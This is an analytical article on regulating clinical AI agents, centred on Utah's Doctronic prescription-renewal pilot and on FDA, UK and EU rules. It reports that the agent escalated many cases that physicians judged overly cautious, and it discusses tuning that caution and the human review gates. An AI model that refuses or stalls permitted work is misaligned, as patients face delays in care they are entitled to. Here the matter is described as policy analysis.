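In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic is testing an agent that decides whether to renew a patient's prescription. In the first phase, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy (level A2). Under the plan, the agent would later send renewals itself (level A3), which the agents that telephone patients can't do.

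The published evidence comes from parties with a stake in the result. Doctronic's physicians judged the agent's decisions, and the company would pay for less of their time if the pilot advanced. The state office that negotiated the contract also decides whether the pilot is working, although state officials say they have no interest in any company's success.

### The rules Utah agreed not to enforce

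Utah law normally lets only licensed people authorize a prescription renewal. The Utah Code defines a regulatory mitigation agreement as a contract that lets a company use an AI product despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates these temporary contracts, and the agency that regulates the field must also sign them. Their main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

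Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed their contract on October 23 and 24, 2025, though it is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that the service went live in December and that the state announced it on January 6, 2026.

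The Division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its agent renews a prescription within the agreed limits. The Division also treats the agent as meeting several duties of telehealth providers, such as documenting the patient's history, as long as the agent follows the agreed steps. Unlike other telehealth providers, the agent doesn't have to keep a medical record that the patient can obtain.

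The Division also won't discipline a physician for unprofessional conduct if she relied on the agent, had no direct contact with the patient, and took part only as the named prescriber. This is hard to reconcile with the Office's public answers, which describe the licensing standards for clinicians in these pilots as "untouched". A patient can still sue the physician, but the physician faces a much weaker threat of losing her license, which normally gives doctors a strong reason to check what goes out under their names.

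Patients keep every legal remedy they had before, and the contract doesn't limit what they, other members of the public or most of the state government can claim from Doctronic. The company must cover the Office and the Division against claims arising from its work. Privacy, security and disclosure laws still apply, and Doctronic may not sell users' data or use it for advertising. Federal law also applies, although the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

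### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose the woman from the first section, who is running out of lisinopril, goes to Doctronic instead of her clinic. She opens a free account and asks for a renewal. The company must first tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how her information will be used, and where she can complain.

An outside identity service then checks who she is. She photographs the label on her pill bottle or an old prescription, and the software reads the drug, dose and instructions and matches the name on the label to her identity. If it can't do this, it turns her away and gives her an address for technical support. Next, it checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for anything more recent. If her doctor has changed the dose since the date on the label, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

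If nothing has changed, the agent asks her why she takes lisinopril, how well it works, and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other drugs and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses, and any blood tests the drug requires. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It can't change her dose or start a new drug. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician in person or by video.

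The agent can renew only the drugs on an agreed list, or formulary. The original list had 192 drugs, including melatonin and the blood thinner apixaban, but no controlled substances. The agent must escalate if it receives conflicting information, if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The contract doesn't set out those thresholds. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that an AI system produced the renewal.

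In the earlier version of this example, the agent searched the woman's clinic record and found that her last blood test was nineteen months old. Doctronic's agent initially had no access to such records. Without them, it has to ask her when she was last tested, and she may misremember.

Her own doctor may not find out either. Doctronic leaves patients to tell their doctors, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported, although it sends its renewals to Surescripts, where connected record systems can retrieve them. Some doctors authorize only a few refills so that the patient has to come back for a test. If she gets the next refill from Doctronic, she loses that prompt to return, much like the imaginary warfarin patient whose agent closed the task too soon.

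### What Doctronic has to report

Each month, Doctronic must report to the Office how many renewals the agent accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report also covers complaints, trends the company's physicians have noticed, and anonymized excerpts from a random sample of cases. Separately, if the company becomes aware that a renewal has harmed a patient's health, it must report the harm.

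That last condition is a weakness because Doctronic may never hear of some injuries. The contract doesn't require the company to contact patients afterwards to ask how they are, as the researchers did in the Nairobi trial. The pilot adds a customer satisfaction survey and an annual review of clinical outcomes only in its final phase. The contract also sets no deadline for reporting an injury, although the state has set a 24-hour deadline in some of its newer pilots.

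About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and had agreed with Doctronic to collect mainly safety data at first. According to the Office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. An outside red team, which deliberately tried to misuse the system, found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience and service in several languages.

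### The three phases

In phase one, a physician reviews every decision before the order goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the agent sends the order and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases each quarter.

Accounts of the pilot conflict on how long phase one lasts. Under the signed contract, it covered the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. The state later changed this, on a date it doesn't give, so that each group of medications advances separately after 250 filled prescriptions in that group. The Office still has to approve each move to the next phase.

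The change is an improvement. Only five of the 192 drugs on the original list are blood thinners or similar drugs. If they made up 2% of requests, about five of the first 250 patients would have been taking them, and the agent could have begun sending those renewals unchecked after physicians had reviewed only those five cases. If the medication groups are the nine classes in the formulary, physicians will now review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the agent can send all kinds itself.

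Accounts also conflict on phase two. Under the contract, physicians review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals after the agent has sent them, and sampling begins only in phase three. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two. The contract is the better guide because the state hasn't listed any change to this arrangement. The contract sets no deadline for the phase-two reviews. A few days' delay seldom matters for a tablet that the patient has taken safely for years, but it could be dangerous if a patient on a blood thinner has started to bleed.

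The contract sets no pass marks for moving between phases, which are the most important part of a release gate. It names the measures that Doctronic will report, including the share of requests the agent approves and how often physicians agree with it, but the Office has to decide after seeing the results whether they are good enough. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a numeric agreement rate as the usual condition for advancing, and a later contract, for Legion Health's agent, has one. That agent renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

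Doctronic's evidence before the launch was also indirect. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants must give the Office a working version to test and attack, along with a list of the test cases they have tried. In its proposal, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, whose authors included both of the company's founders. The agent's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results are weak evidence of how well the agent handles renewals, because a patient who has taken lisinopril for six years needs a check on whether it is still safe for her rather than a diagnosis of a new illness.

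### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose the physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of 250 clean cases is (1 − *p*)^250. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, and smaller when *p* is higher, so 1.2% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The rule of three from earlier sections is a shortcut for this calculation. It gives 3/250, or 1.2%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

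Lower error rates can easily go unnoticed. An agent that makes a serious error in one of every 200 renewals, on average, has a 29% chance of making none in 250 cases.

| Reviews with no serious error | Upper limit on the true rate | Serious errors a year at that limit, in 20,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (blood thinners among the first 250 patients, if 2% of requests) | 45% | Not meaningful for one small group |
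| 250 (phase one as first agreed) | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two as first agreed) | 0.24% | 48 |

Phase three would add little to this evidence, because a sample of 5% to 10% can easily miss rare errors.

Even the limits in the table may be too optimistic. The company reports that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people, and one patient's misunderstanding could affect several prescriptions. Physicians may also miss errors, because they judge each case on the information the agent gathered and can't easily notice a question it should have asked or an answer the patient got wrong.

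### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report them as percentages, which the table converts to numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **The agent recommended a renewal** | **720** |
| The first physician agreed | 655 |
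| The first physician wanted more information, but a second thought the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician thought the renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| **The agent escalated the case** | **280** |
| The physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| The physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore accepted 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians accepted 97%. As an agreement rate, 91% would fall far short of Legion Health's first pass mark, and 97% would narrowly miss it.

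Using a second physician makes some sense, because doctors differ and the first may have been too strict. In most of the disputed cases, the second physician saw no need for the extra information. But second physicians apparently reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second physician had reviewed a sample of the 655 accepted renewals, she might have objected to some of them.

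The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, makes the stronger claim that physicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. Two physicians would have to judge the same random sample of cases independently to establish this, because a second review of only the disputed cases can't show how often physicians agree overall.

All the reviewers worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If it was 250 requests, the agent would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement with the first physician could be from about 86% to 95%. The physicians also saw the agent's recommendation before deciding, so automation bias may have raised their agreement. Doctronic could test for this by adding some unsafe renewals to the queue.

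The 22 renewals that neither physician would have approved deserve the closest attention, because in phase two the agent would send them before a physician saw them. They may not be dangerous, since a physician may only have wanted a recent laboratory result. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements it reported early in the pilot above "minor-to-moderate" risk. That is reassuring, but the company was rating its own agent's mistakes.

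The agent's level of caution could also change. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that the agent escalated unnecessarily. Needless escalations cause delays for patients, but a looser threshold would probably also lead the agent to approve some of the 193 cases per 1,000 that physicians thought it was right to escalate. The Office has said that it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution. If Doctronic adjusts the agent, the count towards 250 ought to start again, but the contract doesn't require this.

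### The medical board's demand for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state in a letter to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it was live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because a patient who keeps refilling a drug without a review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

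The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and the Office could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also said that the board's role was advisory and that letters of this kind should originate in public meetings.

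The reply is a fair defence of phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's main objection, which is mostly about the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made this objection more directly in May, warning that human review would become episodic instead of continuous. Officials also can't rely much on their power to cancel for missed benchmarks, because the contract sets no numerical benchmarks.

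The board's argument has a weakness too, because it describes how renewals should work, while in practice a covering doctor may approve many renewals after a quick look. The agent asks about side effects, interactions and allergies every time. If the usual alternative is a doctor who asks nothing, the agent could be safer even if it is worse than a careful doctor. Nobody knows how often doctors renew prescriptions without asking. The Office acknowledges that there is little national data on how closely doctors review renewals, and the pilot has no comparison group of patients who renew in the ordinary way.

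The two sides have since set up a working group that meets regularly, and the state now presents new proposals to it before approving them. Outside criticism has continued. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted system and the changes get less scrutiny than the original system did. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, has said the company hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown that the system is safe.

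### The May memorandum: records, riskier drugs and malpractice

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded on May 6 to several of the criticisms, starting with the agent's lack of access to medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but a full record also contains test results, blood pressures, diagnoses and doctors' notes. If the lisinopril patient's doctor told her last week to stop the drug because her kidneys were getting worse, the note would be in her record, but the prescription could still look active in the dispensing history.

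The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's record, or hold a free telehealth appointment with the patient, before any renewal. It decided against this because many of the people the pilot is meant to help have no regular doctor and so may have no useful record. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the free appointment on their first or second visit. If patients declined, Doctronic would note the reason and they could still get the renewal.

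The Office defended this choice by pointing out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew drugs with little information. A Utah pharmacist who can't get a prescriber's authorization may dispense an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own files, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Telehealth doctors also refill drugs for patients they have never met. But a pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency refill is meant as a stopgap, whereas Doctronic can supply a patient for 90 days and then renew again. The Office accepts that these settings aren't equivalent and that a patient's past results matter most in long-term illness.

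The Office's other main argument is weaker. It says a full record would add little because the formulary excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the original list included lisinopril, the diabetes drug metformin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, and doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients on all three. The memorandum itself uses metformin as an example of a drug for which recent kidney tests are relevant.

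The Office did propose tighter rules for some drugs, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs | Remove them from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new interacting drugs and medical procedures, and escalate if the patient reports any. Limit the first refill to 30 days. Require recent laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that |
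| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never let the agent renew a short course. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These precautions are sensible, and for the clot-preventing drugs they in effect require at least part of the medical record, because the agent can't release a refill without recent results. But the memorandum sets no rule for two drugs that were also on the formulary: ticagrelor, which works much like clopidogrel, and spironolactone, a diuretic that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, especially in someone who also takes lisinopril.

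The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service. According to those terms, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", has no doctor-patient relationship with users, and owes at most the greater of $200 or six months' fees on any claim. The contract with the state preserved patients' legal remedies but didn't bar Doctronic from asking patients to waive them. The Office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for claims about renewals in the pilot.

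The state has confirmed only some of the resulting changes in detail. It removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets, from the formulary. It also says that companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. The slides for the medical board mention better requirements for records and a clearer process for certain drugs, but give no details. It is therefore unclear whether all the safeguards in the table are binding.

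### The position in December 2026

The Doctronic agreement's 12-month term was due to end in late October 2026 unless the state extended it. Doctronic had to request an extension at least 30 days before the term ended, and the Office had to decide before that end date. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the Office's current guidance allows two. In a version of that guidance from October 24, the Office still described any continuation as a decision it had to make.

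No extension or move to phase two appears to have been publicly announced by early December. The last public confirmation of the pilot's phase came from Fierce Healthcare, which found it still in phase one seven months after it began. If the Office didn't grant an extension, the relief has ended and the agent may no longer authorize renewals. The Office must report to the legislature on its agreements and findings before November 30 each year, so this year's report should show whether it granted one.

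The state has also started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, but no results seem to have appeared. They would be more informative than another few months of the company's own figures, particularly if the evaluators judge a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's recommendations. But unless the evaluators also obtained medical records, they would have to rely on what patients told the agent.

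Utah approved more pilots before these results were available. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reported in October that the state had added three, all of which could eventually operate without human review of each case. August AI renews existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Nolla Health's system diagnoses acne and prescribes a first treatment, and Expect Fitness provides assessments and exercises for pelvic floor therapy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) also covered the launch. According to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the Office signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several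 companies to test tools and report back. The Office has since posted a draft law on clinical AI, according to Nonalgorithmic.

Nolla's system has more authority than Doctronic's because it starts treatment instead of continuing what a doctor chose. But it may be less dangerous, because it can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments. A wrong cream will usually cause irritation and delay, whereas a wrongly renewed blood thinner could kill the patient. Nolla's system also has to block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

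The newer contracts also have clearer gates:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | New treatments, such as Nolla's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the order goes out | One physician, for 250 prescriptions in each medication group | One physician, for 250 requests | Two independent physicians, for hundreds of cases |
| Pass mark for the next phase | None stated | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |
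| Review afterwards | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | The next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term sample | 5% to 10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month, plus every reported injury or disagreement |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should always prevent the system from prescribing. Requiring the system to catch every hard stop is more useful than raising the agreement rate, because an agreement rate counts a missing laboratory result and a potentially fatal interaction equally. Legion Health's agent could pass its first gate with four disagreements in 250 requests, however serious they were. For new treatments, a severe injury also returns the system to full physician review immediately. Doctronic's original contract has no such automatic rule, so the Office would have to decide whether to intervene after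 a serious injury.

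## What national regulators and accreditors require

Utah could waive its own licensing rules for Doctronic but not federal device law, and most hospitals have no waiver of any kind. A company might offer a hospital an agent for patients with high blood pressure. The agent reads the record of the woman who takes lisinopril, finds that her blood pressure is still too high, and suggests raising her dose from 10 to 20 milligrams. In one version, a doctor reads the suggestion and writes the order (A1). In another, the agent fills in the order and the doctor approves it (A2). In the most independent, the agent sends the order itself if the case meets conditions the hospital has set (A3).

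Companies and hospitals must follow statutes and regulations. Guidance sets out how an authority interprets those rules, or what a professional body recommends, and a company may depart from it at its own risk. Most of what authorities have published specifically about language models is guidance.

### When US law treats the agent as a device

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs the FDA's authorization before selling it, unless the device is low-risk, and must report serious injuries afterwards. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if the software meets four criteria. The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. The agency revised this guidance on January 6 without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review (2026),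 and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29.

| To escape device law, the software must | The lisinopril agent |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Passes if it uses readings from clinic visits. Probably fails if it analyses a stream of readings from a wearable monitor |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Passes while it only makes suggestions |
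| Support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it | Passes if it lists options, such as a higher dose or a second drug. Fails if it sends the order |
| Let the professional review the basis for the recommendation independently | Passes only if it shows the readings, test results and guideline it used, and the doctor has time to read them |

The A1 version can therefore stay outside device law. The A3 version almost certainly falls under it, because it places orders by itself, which goes well beyond supporting a doctor's decision. None of the FDA's examples covers software that does this.

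The A2 version is harder to classify. The FDA exempts standard sets of orders that a clinician can choose from. A single completed order looks more like what the FDA calls a specific treatment output, which fails the third criterion. But since January, the FDA has said it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy.

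A strict reading of this exception would exclude the lisinopril agent, because a doctor could reasonably add a second drug instead of raising the dose. But the FDA's own examples are looser. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, even though doctors often have several acceptable ones to choose from. The guidance doesn't explain how to decide when only one option is appropriate, so a company has a lot of room to interpret the exception in its own favour.

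According to the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the FDA no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry can't review the software's reasoning. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin is exempt, but software that sounds an alarm for sepsis counts as a device.

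The fourth criterion is a poor fit for language models. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the software and the results of clinical validation, so that a doctor can judge whether they apply to her patients. A company that rents a general-purpose model usually can't describe everything the model learned from. It could instead show the guideline and the patient's results, since the FDA accepts other ways of enabling independent review. But naming a source may not be enough. The FDA classes a hypothetical tool for ranking depression treatments as a device partly because it doesn't give doctors the full reports of the studies it relies on.

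The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, and gives little assurance about what they actually do. The FDA warns that automation bias can lead doctors to follow wrong advice or overlook problems the software didn't mention. But a product could meet the criterion and doctors could still miss most errors, as they did in the simulation with drafted messages.

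If the agent instead told the woman herself to take two tablets, it would be a device, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products aimed at patients.

### The closest product the FDA has cleared

On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced the clearance in June 2026 and described UpDoc as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model.

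The clinician first chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan. This puts UpDoc at level A3. However, Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and it calls the clearance narrow. The FDA has authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but apparently none in which a language model itself chooses a drug or dose.

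UpDoc took the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case d-Nav, another system for adjusting insulin. The FDA's summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The company submitted software tests, a risk analysis and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. That is reasonable evidence for a fixed dosing rule, but the summary doesn't report how often the conversation records a wrong number. If a patient says "one-fifty" and the app logs 115, the algorithm will work as designed but calculate the dose from the wrong reading.

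The maker of the lisinopril agent could copy this design. A doctor would set the target blood pressure, the highest dose and the potassium level above which the dose must not be increased. Ordinary software would apply those rules, while the language model would talk to the patient and collect the readings. The model could no longer take an unusual medical history into account when setting the dose, but the agent would be much easier to test.

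### Approved plans for later changes

A device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which allows the maker to make specified changes later without another submission. In nonbinding guidance, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, give the methods and pass marks for testing them, and assess their risks. A maker that relies on an authorized plan must keep to it, so it can release a change only after the change passes the tests agreed with the FDA.

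UpDoc's plan allows new default settings, newly approved insulins, extra dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, changes to the screens and languages, and new ways of entering data. The FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists only these five. Every update must pass all the automated tests, data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

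The listed changes don't include replacing the language model, although vendors replace their models often. The company would have to decide whether a replacement needed a new submission. If the model made clinical choices, a plan that allowed replacements would also need a statistical pass mark, and the company would have to repeat a test of perhaps thousands of cases for every new model.

### What the FDA's advisers have considered

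The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met in November 2024 to discuss devices that use generative AI. Its members stressed that testing before release would not be enough and that such devices would need monitoring in use. In November 2025 the committee discussed mental health, including how to distinguish AI companions, therapy chatbots and decision-support tools (Manatt Health, *Health AI Policy Tracker*, 2026). The committee only advises, so a developer does not have to follow its views unless the FDA makes them conditions of authorization.

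The FDA is also testing a more lenient route, called TEMPO, for digital products that manage chronic illness. The agency may choose not to enforce some requirements while a company collects data on patients. The first participant, in July 2026, was a glucose-monitoring programme from Dexcom. TEMPO is tied to a Medicare payment model called ACCESS, which pays between $180 and $360 per patient per year. Manatt Health expects such low payments to push participants towards automation. A blood-pressure agent could suit the scheme well, but a company earning $180 a year from a patient has little money to pay a clinician to review each dose change.

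### HTI-5 and the end of the disclosure duty

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required the makers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about the predictive tools they supply, including what data each tool learned from, who funded it, which patients it is intended for, its known risks, its test results and how the maker will monitor it. The makers must also manage the tools' risks. The rule defines predictive tools broadly enough to include a language model that recommends treatment.

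The disclosure and risk-management duties end on December 28, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The change comes from HTI-5, a deregulatory rule finalized on October 26, 2026 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme. The rule removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The proposal described in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria. ONC dropped many of those cuts but kept the one that ends these duties.

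ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the disclosures were mainly useful to the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor tools, so it didn't matter much that doctors ignored them during visits.

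The commenters have the better argument. ONC's reasoning doesn't cover the A1 version of the agent, which can avoid the FDA's device rules because it only advises. Once HTI-5 takes effect, the rule against discrimination will be the main federal rule aimed at such a tool, and it doesn't require the tool to be accurate. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with each model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

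### Guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and its accreditation can help a hospital qualify for Medicare payments. In September 2025, it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. It has seven elements:

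- policies and a governance structure for AI
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

A hospital following this guidance would name someone responsible for the lisinopril agent, test it on local patients, tell patients about it where appropriate and keep checking its performance. The guidance sets no error rate at which the hospital should reject the agent or stop using it.

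*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), describes how Bryan Health reviews proposed AI tools. Groups for clinical care, IT and security, law, quality and data analysis each have a 12-question assessment. A central group decides whether a tool needs all five reviews and combines the results into a risk profile. Bryan Health was still working out how to oversee tools after release.

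### A draft bill and a supervising agent

Senator Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate's health committee, has drafted a PATIENT AI Act, which imposes no duties while it remains a draft. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists him among those who had already objected that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions that Congress hadn't written into the device statute.

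The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research, has a programme called ADVOCATE that aims to develop an agent that can manage cardiovascular disease and win FDA authorization, along with a second agent to supervise it. Existing rules don't yet handle this kind of product well. Full proposals were due on April 1, 2026, and ARPA-H expected to choose teams by June, but Manatt Health still listed the selection as pending when it updated its tracker in July.

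ADVOCATE is a research programme, so its supervising agent is not an FDA requirement. How well the supervisor works will depend on the data it receives. If the treating agent never asks about potassium, a supervisor that reads only the conversation may miss the omission, as the automated checkers of visit notes often did. A supervisor that receives laboratory results and pharmacy records directly would be more likely to catch it.

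### The United Kingdom

British device law is binding and has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support. Software that recommends treatment for an individual patient is generally a medical device, so even the A1 version would have to comply. However, much stand-alone software falls into Class I, the lowest risk class, in which makers declare their own products compliant. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move some software into higher classes that require outside assessment. A hospital in England would also have to meet the safety-case standards that apply to Dora.

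The MHRA's AI Airlock lets companies work through regulatory problems with the agency before they seek approval. Two of its first five products could invent content. One was a Philips tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report, and the other was SmartGuideline, which uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The tests looked at how a maker might detect hallucinations and show that it had controlled them. They provide evidence for future rules, but taking part doesn't give a product permission to enter the market. Unlike the makers of these two tools, a maker of the lisinopril agent would also have to deal with cases where a guideline is quoted correctly but is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys.

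NHS England's 2025 guidance covers AI scribes, which are less powerful than clinical agents. A tool that only transcribes speech may fall outside medical device law, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the visit is likely to count as a device, and NHS England expects it to have at least Class I status. NHS England also asks hospitals to complete a data protection assessment and a safety case. The document is guidance, but other laws make several of the duties it describes binding. In the United States, Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some outside any federal regulation. States have begun to add their own rules, and Louisiana and Rhode Island now require providers to tell patients when AI records a visit.

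The MHRA also set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, which published its report on September 10, 2026. According to *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, the Commission emphasises responsibility across the whole health system and throughout a product's life. The Commission's recommendations will bind companies and hospitals only if the government or the MHRA turns them into rules.

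ai@cam itself warns that a "human in the loop" can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made. That is a fair description of the risk in the A2 version of the agent. Class I status would do little about it, since no outside body would have to check whether doctors read the orders they approve.

### The European Union

Two binding laws apply to the agent in the EU. One is the Medical Device Regulation, which places software that informs treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher. The software is Class IIb if a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong dose of lisinopril can raise potassium to dangerous levels, so the company should expect at least Class IIb. From Class IIa upwards, an independent assessor called a notified body must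 examine the product before sale. The A1 version also needs this examination, although it could avoid device law altogether in the United States. A hospital that builds its own agent for in-house use, as Saint-Luc did with its assistant, follows a lighter set of conditions.

The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it uses AI and must be assessed by a notified body. The maker must manage risks, document the system, control the quality of its data, keep logs and design the product for human oversight. The maker can combine the evidence for the AI Act and medical device law in one set of documents and one assessment.

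Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs for at least six months. Neither article requires a doctor to approve every order. The Act does require two people to verify a match before anyone acts on remote biometric identification, so the lack of a similar rule for medical devices was a deliberate choice. An A3 agent could comply if the hospital could monitor it closely and intervene in time. The GDPR may be stricter, since it restricts significant decisions about a person that software makes alone.

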